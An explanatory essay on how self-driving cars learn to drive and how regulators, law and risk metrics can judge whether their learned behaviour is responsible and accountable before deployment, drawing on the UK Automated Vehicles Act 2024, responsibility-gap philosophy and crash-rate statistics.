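# Assessing whether learned driving behaviour is responsible and accountable before deployment

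## How vehicles learn to drive and how they are approved

In automated driving, hardware and software drive the vehicle instead of a person. In 2026, cars with nobody at the wheel carry paying passengers in a number of cities. The largest American operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By early November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities and giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to 网易科技's *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* (2026), a Chinese review of the industry.

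Engineers trained the models that drive these cars on recorded driving and in simulation. Much of the cars' behaviour comes from this training, not from written rules covering every situation. An authority deciding whether to approve such a car therefore cannot tell how it will drive simply by reading a set of rules.

### Assistance and automation

The field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. Its basic concept is the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment except deciding where to go: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, reacting to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. An automated driving system, or ADS, can perform the whole task on a sustained basis, though perhaps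 only on certain roads. A driver-assistance feature performs part of the task while a human does the rest and supervises.

SAE distinguishes six levels of driving automation. Level 0 has none. At Level 1 the car helps with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while a driver supervises. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it brings the car to a stable stop itself if a part fails or the car leaves the conditions it can handle. Level 5 is the same, with no limits on where the car can go. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS).

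The SAE levels describe who has which job, regardless of how well they do it. A driver who reads messages while a Level 2 feature steers is negligent but is still the driver. This matters because the best driver assistance now looks a lot like automation. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, picks lanes and handles junctions for an entire trip. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as carrying out 100% of the dynamic driving task. That cannot be quite right under SAE's definition, since watching the road is part of the task and the human is still doing it. But the paper also concludes, as SAE's scheme suggests, that the driver remains responsible. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) agrees, and adds that the occupants of a fully automated vehicle will not be responsible for its driving, which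 means someone else must be.

The same model of car can run at different levels of automation, so the model alone does not establish whether a person or the system was driving. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater sold without steering wheel or pedals, has carried the public in Austin since September 2026 and in Dallas since November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In the taxi service it runs at Level 4, inside a mapped area and off the freeways. Tesla has also tested Cybercabs at Level 2, with a test driver at the wheel, and one of those was travelling at about 85 km/h on a Philadelphia freeway when it hit another vehicle, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish summary of crash reports to the US road safety regulator.

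### Ways of learning to drive

In imitation learning, the developer records what human drivers saw and did. The training procedure then compares the model's steering and acceleration with the human's at each recorded moment, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to shrink the difference. In 1989, the research vehicle ALVINN already turned camera images of 30 by 32 points into steering, using a network with 29 units in its hidden layer (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). The main change since then has been scale, as carmakers can now draw on millions of hours of driving from their customers' cars.

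A model trained this way drives smoothly in ordinary traffic, because most recorded driving is ordinary traffic. Its characteristic weakness is that small errors compound, a problem that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces through decades of research. If the model drifts slightly from what a human would have done, it ends up in a position that good drivers seldom get into, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover. Its next action is likely to be a bit worse, and the errors can grow until the car leaves its route or hits something. The model also copies the recorded drivers' habits, both good and bad.

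In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator, gaining points for outcomes such as smooth progress and losing them for collisions or illegal moves. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise its total score over the drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach in which a model first learns to drive competently by imitation, then uses reinforcement learning to practise rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic. They argue that this can take a model past human drivers' performance, because it is no longer trained to resemble them. That is possible, but they also concede that the gains depend on how realistic the simulator is and how the developer designs the score. Designing the score is partly an ethical choice, because whoever sets it decides how much a pedestrian's wait counts against a passenger's delay.

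Developers also differ in how they divide up the driving task. In the classical modular design, one component locates the car, another detects its surroundings and predicts how other road users will move, another plans a path, and a last one turns the path into steering and braking. These modules can be learned as well as hand-written, and Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, find that AI already plays the main part in localisation, perception and planning, and a smaller one in control. Engineers can inspect what passes between the modules, so if the car ran a red light, the log may show that the perception module classified the light as green. But such a mistake affects the later modules, and a fixed interface, such as a box around each object, discards details that the planner could have used.

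An end-to-end model is a single trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor input into a planned path or into controls. Tesla moved to this design in 2024, when version 12 of its software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one neural network. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Wayve, a British company, also trains one model for the whole driving task.

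Waymo presents its system as an alternative to pure end-to-end design, but the contrast is less sharp than its marketing suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the company can train end to end, but which also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. This is still an end-to-end system under Guan and colleagues' broad definition. The larger difference is a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and warns that pure end-to-end designs, meaning those of its competitors, risk failures that nobody can explain.

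The newest family is vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with a language model to produce driving actions and sometimes describe those actions in words. Developers hope that general knowledge from text will help in scenes that driving data hardly covers. Waymo's cars use a more limited version, in which a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini supplies hints to the driving model. For example, it may suggest turning round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear. Waymo does not use the vision-language model to drive because it is too slow for real-time control and its spatial reasoning is too weak.

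By late 2026, cars on public roads use imitation learning, reinforcement learning, end-to-end training, language models and remnants of modular systems, usually several in the same car. In the United States, Waymo and Tesla carry passengers with no one at the wheel. Jacobs reports in *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected* that WeRide began driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in late 2025 and that Baidu and Pony.ai run services in Chinese cities.

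### A pedestrian at a crossing

Take a crossing without lights. A woman with a pram stands at the kerb, half turned away. Should the car stop?

In a rule-based system, an engineer writes a rule such as "yield if a person is within two metres of the crossing and the car can still brake comfortably". An inspector can find that rule in the code, ask why the distance is two metres and not three, and confirm that every car of the type has it.

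A learned system has no such line. The network combines the numbers that make up the camera image with millions or billions of weights and produces a path, which may or may not slow before the crossing. The tendency to yield is spread across those weights and comes from the drivers in the recordings and the scores in the simulator. If those drivers often rolled past people who were not looking, the model has probably learned to do the same. A checking layer like Waymo's gives an inspector something more definite to examine, but Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too. A check for collisions might well also pass a car that creeps towards the pram without touching it.

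Watching the car once is not enough either. The International Transport Forum warns that systems of this kind can behave differently even on the same sensor inputs. Some models pick at random among several plausible paths, and small differences in timing or rounding inside the computer can change a close decision. On a real street, the inputs are never the same. The lighting changes, or the car arrives ten centimetres further to the left, and such differences can determine whether it stops or goes in a borderline case.

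Suppose passengers then complain that the car brakes for people who are only waiting for a bus near the crossing. The developer retrains the car with added examples, and the needless braking stops. But the same weights also determine how the car responds to the woman with the pram, so it may now yield to her later than before, or not at all. Because no rule was edited, someone has to test that situation again to find the change.

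It is unclear how often driving software changes after approval. The International Transport Forum describes code that may rewrite itself in use and so invalidate the original certificate. Waymo says that software flags poor driving in its fleet's records, engineers retrain the model and test it in simulation, and the new version is released only after a safety review. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar process for large driving models in general. If this is normal practice, the software changes one release at a time and an authority can track the changes, but the certificate still describes the previous version.

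Three international standards cover the engineering side of such problems. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, either because the design was inadequate for the situation or because people misused the system in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. If a learned driver fails to yield to the pram while every sensor and chip is working, the failure falls under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

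### The operational design domain

No ADS now in service drives everywhere. The developer of each system states its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature for traffic jams on freeways and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. It describes the level and the ODD together as a promise from the developer to the public about what the feature can do. This view is useful because it gives an authority something to hold the developer to.

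Software can easily keep a car inside a line on a map, but a limit such as "no flooded roads" works only if the car detects the water in time. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* reports that Waymo stopped its service in the city for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads.

The ODD also limits what a safety record can prove. The Cybercab's low-speed trips around Austin give an authority very little evidence of how safe a driverless Cybercab would be on a freeway.

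### Three routes to the road

Traditional regulation sets standards for the vehicle and separately licenses the person who drives it. An automated driving system (ADS) is both machine and driver, and existing approval routes handle this in different ways.

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle against set requirements before the maker may sell it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that the newer rules for automated driving set requirements over a range of conditions instead of a few fixed tests, and that authorities can retest cars already on the market.

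Under the American system of self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards. Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo, el robotaxi de Elon Musk frena a tiempo* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which lacks the usual manual controls.

A permit allows a particular company to test or run a service in a particular place. A company may need one even if its vehicle is already certified or approved. Tesla lacks the permits needed to carry passengers without a driver in California, so people drive its cars there. Baidu received China's first commercial driverless permits in 2022, for Chongqing and Wuhan.

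All of these routes face what Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* calls a chicken-and-egg problem: people want to know that a system is safe before it drives at scale, but only driving at scale produces the crash data that would show whether it is. According to the International Transport Forum, American drivers kill someone about once every 74 million miles. Tesla had reported 3.3 million driverless miles by October 2026, and average human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.04 deaths over that distance, so a record with no deaths would be almost no evidence that its system is safe. Waymo's 271 million miles, up to June 2026, are far more informative, but Waymo had to put its cars on the road to collect them.

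Developers try to fill the gap with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. This argument has to establish more than a low crash rate. A woman pushing a pram has a claim to careful and lawful treatment even when nobody hits her, and she needs someone to complain to if the car treats her badly. What could show, before deployment, that learned driving is responsible in this sense, and that an identifiable person or organisation will answer for it?

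## What responsibility and accountability mean when no human is driving

Suppose a car with nobody at the wheel rolls onto a crossing as a woman steps out with a pram. It hits the pram and breaks her wrist. People may give different answers about who is responsible without really disagreeing, because "responsible" has several meanings.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because of a fly in her eye, she is only causally responsible for their deaths, and few people would blame her. If she dropped the tube in order to kill them, she is also morally responsible, which means that others would be right to blame or punish her. In both cases she also had role responsibility, meaning the duties that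 came with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

The car is causally responsible for the broken wrist. It cannot be morally responsible, because blaming or punishing it would have no effect on it. Role responsibility lies with people such as the engineers who must test its software and the staff who must maintain its brakes.

Legal liability is whatever the law makes someone pay or suffer for a harm, and it does not always require blame. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's carelessness, for example. Accountability is a relationship between people. Under Mark Bovens's definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) applies this definition to people in public office. It also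 suits a company that runs driverless cars on public streets, where the forum could be a court or a regulator. An insurer can settle the company's liability for an injury without providing any accountability if it pays and explains nothing.

The driving itself can also be responsible, in the sense that it meets the standards owed to other road users. A car can drive responsibly with nobody accountable for it. For example, it might always yield to pedestrians while its developer hides behind a shell company and ignores letters. A company can also be accountable for irresponsible driving if it explains every incident and pays compensation promptly, but its cars keep frightening people off crossings.

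*When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) makes a similar distinction between safety and accountability. A car that avoids a crash by breaking a traffic law may have driven safely, but someone still has to justify the breach. The paper also calls safety a prerequisite for accountability, but the company with the frightening cars is a counterexample. It defines accountability as the system's own ability to explain its decisions, which would be useful but would not make it possible to fine the car.

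An authority can partly settle who is responsible for a car by refusing to approve it until a company accepts responsibility. It is harder to decide whether it is fair to make anyone accept that responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, it often is not fair. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

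1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot foresee or control its particular learned behaviours.
3. Nobody else can either.
4. So for some harms there is nobody whom it is just to hold responsible.

The first premise fits how people treat ordinary machines. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user could have expected it. According to Matthias, a manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do.

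Nobody can write that manual for a learning machine. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers have to infer this from tests. If it keeps learning while in use, it has to try things that may fail. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but neither it nor the people running the building could have predicted this wait. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and so would have to face the gap.

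Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies it to AI systems that start other AI systems, where a user's general instruction may be several steps away from the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify four responsibility gaps. The first, which Matthias described, is that there may be nobody to blame. The second is that the people involved may be unable to explain to each other what they did and why. The third is that citizens may be unable to get an explanation from public bodies. The fourth is that engineers or managers may not see preventing harm as their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it. This last gap exists before any crash, so an authority can look for it before approving a car.

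Each premise has critics. The handbook chapter rejects the first using the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control during the seizure, but she had weighed the known risk and chosen to drive, and most people would hold her responsible. If she is responsible, then foreseeing the kind of harm and freely choosing to risk it is enough for responsibility. The chapter concludes that when a self-driving car hits someone, the most obvious culprit is its occupant.

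That conclusion does not suit a robotaxi, whose passenger knows about as much about the software as a bus passenger knows about the driver's health. The argument applies better to the company that put the car on the street, but not fully. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy largely because she should have taken the train. A company that tested its car thoroughly and had good reasons to release it took a risk without doing anything wrong. It should still have to explain any crash and pay for the harm, but blame seems out of place.

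The second premise is true of a single movement of the car, but misleading about the developer's part in it. The developer chooses the recordings, the scores used in training, the date of release and the places where the car may drive. None of these choices determines that the car will roll towards this pram on this day, but together they largely determine how often such things happen. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without proper warnings, but sets this aside as "a different point". It is the main point for an authority, which has to judge the decision to release the car. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a manager who knowingly puts an insufficiently predictable vehicle on the road can be to blame. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say.

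Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning in use. If driving software changes only when a new version is released, as Waymo describes, its maker can test the exact version that will drive. Testing will not reveal everything the network has learned, but the maker can no longer blame the software's behaviour on changes it made to itself after testing.

The trouble with the third premise is often that too many people had some control. The handbook chapter describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made things worse. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. A driverless car may likewise involve a carmaker, a software developer, a mapping company, an operator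 and the authority that approved it. The law can deal with much of this difficulty by naming one of them in advance as the responsible party.

Others accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept the same for learning machines if the risk is as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and that in practice this proposal would leave that decision to engineers. Courts similarly used to rely on doctors' opinions when judging medical negligence, but have moved away from this because those opinions can serve the profession's own interests.

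The handbook chapter goes further and suggests that a programmer can prevent the harm from happening again without anyone being punished, and that a funeral can affirm a victim's dignity. That may be true, but someone must still be obliged to make the repair, and a funeral does not give the family an explanation.

So although there will probably be crashes for which nobody deserves blame, the gap argument does not rule out making someone explain them and pay. Matthias himself seems to have come to see the problem as one of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that to close the gap, society has to take on the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

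### Meaningful human control

Another response is to design the car, and the organisation around it, so that the gap does not arise. This approach draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a philosophical account of it with two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing, and neither requires a person to be driving.

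Tracking means the behaviour of the whole system, people included, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. At the crossing, these include the woman's interest in getting across unhurt and the passenger's wish to arrive on time. The car meets the condition if it would slow down because she is about to cross, and would drive on if she were only waiting for a bus. It does not need to represent these reasons explicitly, although some researchers try to build planners that follow them. Meeting the condition at a busy crossing is much harder than in a dedicated lane with readable signs and fairly predictable encounters, where Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a driverless car could do it.

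The word "relevant" is difficult because the people involved want different things. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's driver assistance and noted whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had not in any of the 37 passages where drivers described feeling unsafe. It had also not done so in 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe, and some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to override the car. A feeling of safety is therefore a poor guide to whether a car tracks even its own driver's reasons. The study did not cover the reasons of people outside the car, which matter most when there is no driver.

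Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one identifiable person involved in its design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also recognise that others may rightly call them to account for it, and be able to live up to that role. Tracing fails, for example, if managers understand the car's limits but do not care about them, while the staff who do care lack the skill to address them.

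Explainable software does not guarantee tracing, because an explanation may come only after a crash and reach only a few experts. Tracing is also possible without explainable software, because a manager who knows that nobody can explain the car's behaviour and releases it anyway understands enough to answer for the decision.

When tracing fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

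The standard example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, but its emergency braking was not enabled. Prosecutors charged the test operator, who was supposed to be watching the road. She could have intervened and failed to, so she was partly responsible. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber had chosen to test unfinished technology on public roads, and that Arizona had allowed it to attract technology companies. They argue that both owed the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

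Driver assistance makes it easy to create moral crumple zones, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator where the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning on every automated trial. Only the driver could prevent the crash. The harder the drivers and the automation steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. The group was small and young, but the set-up resembles many cars on sale, in which the driver does less but remains legally responsible for everything. Taking the driver out removes this crumple zone, but the blame may then fall on a remote assistant watching several cars at once.

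### Britain's answer: a company on a public register

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the problem of many hands by requiring a company to be made responsible for each self-driving vehicle in advance. A British minister, the Secretary of State, may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an authorised self-driving entity, which will typically be the carmaker or the software developer, according to an overview published by Mondaq, a legal news site. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test, and its name goes on a public register.

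If a journey needs no responsible person in the vehicle, there is a second role, the licensed no-user-in-charge operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The official explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* compare it to a bus operator, with duties that include maintenance, insurance and knowing where its vehicles are. One company can fill both roles, but the duties remain separate.

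Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a trip. The person in the driving seat is then the "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The user must still stay awake and fit to drive, may not use a mobile phone, and remains responsible for things like insurance, parking and children's seatbelts. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends once the allotted time has run out. The Secretary of State must set requirements to make that time long enough and to ensure that the car stays safe if the user doesn't respond. This should keep the user from being blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent, though much depends on how much time the requirements allow.

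A self-driving car commits a traffic infraction when it does anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person did it. According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the self-driving entity then faces civil sanctions, including fines, orders to put things right and orders to comply. The Secretary of State can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single infraction. Separate inspectors will investigate serious incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

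The criminal offences in this scheme mainly concern information. The Secretary of State can require either company to hand over documents or send someone to answer questions. Withholding information or giving false answers is an offence, and the penalties are heavier if the falsehood concerns safety and someone dies or is seriously injured. A company may also have to nominate an individual who is responsible for what it tells the government and can be guilty alongside it. The company and the individual each have a defence if they took due care.

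This emphasis is sensible because approval depends heavily on what the developer discloses. But it also means a person who drives carelessly risks a criminal conviction, while a company whose car drives the same way will usually face civil sanctions. A rich company can absorb a fine, so losing its authorisation would be a more serious penalty.

Under an earlier law of 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays injured people without waiting for fault to be decided, and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

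Much of the 2024 scheme is not yet in force. Carrilho reported for Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government was aiming to implement it fully in 2027.

### Widen and Koopman's answer: a "computer driver"

In the United States, the injured woman could normally bring two kinds of claim. To prove negligence, she must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her loss. That duty is well established for human drivers, because everyone on the road owes everyone else reasonable care. To prove product liability, she must show that the product was defective, for instance because its design was unreasonably dangerous.

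As Mukherjee and Chang put it, the law of civil wrongs recognises tools, which people control, and persons, who answer for themselves, and an autonomous system is neither. Someone injured by a driverless car cannot sue the car for negligence. She can sue its maker, but she would have to find the careless act somewhere in years of engineering. Product liability does not require her to prove carelessness in the same way, but she still has to identify the defect. In many American states this means showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a network with billions of weights, she would need experts and access to the training records, which could easily cost more than a court would award for a broken wrist.

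*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". Anyone harmed by its negligent driving could then bring a negligence claim against the manufacturer. A later paper, *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen), sets the standard as the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The computer driver is a legal fiction that owns nothing and has no rights. It exists so that a jury can judge the driving as it would judge a person's.

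The proposal would leave most existing law unchanged. The manufacturer could still argue that the woman was partly at fault for stepping out without looking, and pay less if the jury agrees. American states would keep regulating drivers while the federal government regulates equipment. Treating a self-driving car purely as equipment would shift power from the states to the federal government.

It also avoids the first premise of the gap argument. Negligence law compares the driving with an outside standard, and does not excuse a driver who was doing her best. The same rule, applied to a computer driver, makes the manufacturer pay for poor driving whether or not anyone at the company could have foreseen it. The standard may be stricter than it sounds. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* describes how courts throughout the common-law world stretched the idea of fault in motor cases, so that,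 in the words of an Australian law commission in 1984, it "lost a great deal of [its] original meaning". If judges find fault in small lapses by human drivers, they would presumably be as strict with a computer driver.

Several European countries go further and make the vehicle's keeper liable without any proof of fault. Lohmann (2016), in *Liability Issues Concerning Self-Driving Vehicles*, considers this a workable way to compensate victims. However, it doesn't settle what the manufacturer owes or whether the car drove badly. The computer-driver test does assess the driving, but its human benchmark can be too lenient. The manufacturer may owe the woman nothing if the car's sensors could have detected her in the dark but an attentive human would have missed her.

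### A behaviour that nobody chose

Suppose the crash happened after the retraining described earlier, which was meant to address passengers' complaints about needless braking near a bus stop. The new version passed every test in the developer's simulator, but it had become slower to yield to anyone who stood still and half turned away, a change that nobody had programmed, wanted or known about.

On Matthias's view, this looks like a responsibility gap, because no engineer could have predicted that specific behaviour. But anyone who retrains a car to brake less for people near a crossing knows that it may brake too little, so the kind of harm was foreseeable. Someone also decided how many standing pedestrians to include in the tests, and someone approved the release. If the tests were inadequate, those people may deserve blame. If the tests were as good as anyone could have made them, perhaps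 nobody does, but the company can still explain what it changed and why it thought the change was safe.

The British scheme, once fully in force, handles this case well. A driver who fails to give way to someone already on a zebra crossing commits an offence, so the car has committed an infraction whether or not anyone intended it. The insurer pays for the wrist injury. The self-driving entity is on the register, and the Secretary of State can demand the test results and suspend the authorisation. If the car had then driven on with the pram caught underneath, much as a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the operator would also have to explain why it failed to detect the problem and respond.

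Under product liability, the update helps the woman because she can offer the previous version, which yielded in time, as the reasonable alternative design. The manufacturer will answer that the old version's needless braking caused other dangers, such as rear-end collisions, and the two sides' experts will argue about which version was safer overall. If the law instead treated the computer as the driver, the jury would only have to decide whether an attentive human would have yielded to her. It could find for her without hearing about the update, which would make the case cheaper but may leave the cause unexamined.

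Now suppose the car misses the pram by a few centimetres, and the woman is badly frightened but nobody is hurt. Her negligence claim probably fails because she has no injury or damage. In California, the police could send the company a notice of noncompliance. In Britain, the car has still committed an infraction, so a regulator can pursue the matter if it finds out.

Neither legal answer guarantees tracing. The British entity may have divided the work so finely that one team knew about the bus-stop complaints, another knew how few standing pedestrians the tests contained, and the manager who signed the release knew neither. The individual it nominates is responsible for the accuracy of what it tells the government, but need not understand how the car behaves around people at crossings. An authority could check for tracing before approval by asking the company who decided the new version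 was ready, and questioning that person about what the car does when someone stands at the kerb with her back half turned.

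## Unreasonable risk, and whether fewer crashes are enough

A manager who has to defend the release of a driverless car will probably claim either that it poses no unreasonable risk or that it crashes less often than people do. Engineers call these claims "absence of unreasonable risk" and "positive risk balance". Neither implies the other, though companies often treat them as the same claim.

### Two definitions of "safe enough"

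Absence of unreasonable risk is how ISO 26262, the standard on faults in a vehicle's electronics, defines safety. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the chain of terms behind it:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in the situation at hand.
- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
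- Harm is physical injury to people.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or something the designers did not intend.

Most of this is technical, but whether a risk is unacceptable is a moral judgement, and the standard leaves open who makes it. Oddly, under the last definition, a car that rolls through stop signs is not malfunctioning if its designers meant it to do so. ISO 21448 covers more, including hazards caused by a poor specification or by the limits of the technology.

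Positive risk balance means that a system causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated driving was not justifiable unless it promised at least some reduction in harm. The commission listed this alongside several other rules, but the car industry usually quotes it alone.

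A system can be free of unreasonable risk without having a positive risk balance. Carmakers typically list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until it is acceptable. ISO 26262 does not require them to add up the remaining risks and compare the total with human driving. People may also knowingly accept a worse total. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public tolerates some risk from a technology if it sees enough benefit. A town might accept a slow shuttle that bumps into things slightly more often than a human driver would, because it gets housebound people to the doctor.

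A positive risk balance does not rule out unreasonable risk either. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. A regulator would be unlikely to call that reasonable. The American road safety regulator tends to judge dangerous behaviours one at a time. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall software that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The regulator has not historically weighed such defects against a vehicle's overall crash rate.

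According to Nolte and colleagues, UN and EU rules define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven vehicle. This brings unreasonable risk closer to the idea of a positive risk balance. Careful drivers presumably crash less than drivers in general, so a system that meets this standard should also have a positive risk balance. But a system could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one. German rules are less consistent. One passage compares the risk from automated vehicles with the ordinary risk of local traffic, while another forbids them to endanger life and limb at all, which no car could satisfy.

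### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without killing anyone. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of such a record is e^(−rn). At 95% confidence, the record rules out any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, it rules out rates above about 3/n. After 3 million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as one death per million miles.

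The United States had an estimated one death per 74 million miles driven in 2022. To show that its system does no worse, a developer would need it to drive three times that distance, or 222 million miles, without a death. The American rate has fallen since then, which raises the requirement. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, for instance, it is 250 million miles. Britain has about one death per 192 million miles, so the same proof there would take 576 million miles.

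Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using an earlier death rate, they calculated a figure of 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover. They concluded that developers could not prove their systems safe by test driving alone.

The required distance is shortest when there are no deaths. A single death raises it from 3 to about 4.7 times the average distance between deaths, or 350 million miles at the 2022 rate. Proving a modest improvement requires much more driving. The number of deaths over a given distance varies by chance by roughly its square root, so a 10% reduction can be distinguished from chance only over about 18 billion miles, a distance in which human drivers would have caused about 240 deaths.

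All this assumes that the same version of the software drove every mile. Suppose a fleet has driven 222 million miles without a death and then receives retrained software. The old miles are good evidence about the new version only if it drives like the old one, and the authority needs to know whether it does. If the new version drove its first 5 million miles without a death, that record alone would not rule out a death every 1.7 million miles, about 44 times the human rate. The new version is very unlikely to be that bad, but that judgement rests on what the engineers know about the change and how they tested it. Even a fleet that covers 4 million miles a week needs about a year to reach 222 million, so a developer that updates its software every few weeks will never reach that total on one version.

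Crashes may not be independent. Koopman and Widen point out that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a bad update or a power cut that disables the traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once. This risk might not show up in years of good results.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can produce useful results about injuries sooner. But it is uncertain how well a low injury rate predicts a low death rate.

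### Waymo's record against human drivers

The strongest outcome evidence so far is Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026. The comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal regulator, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and mileage statistics for passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

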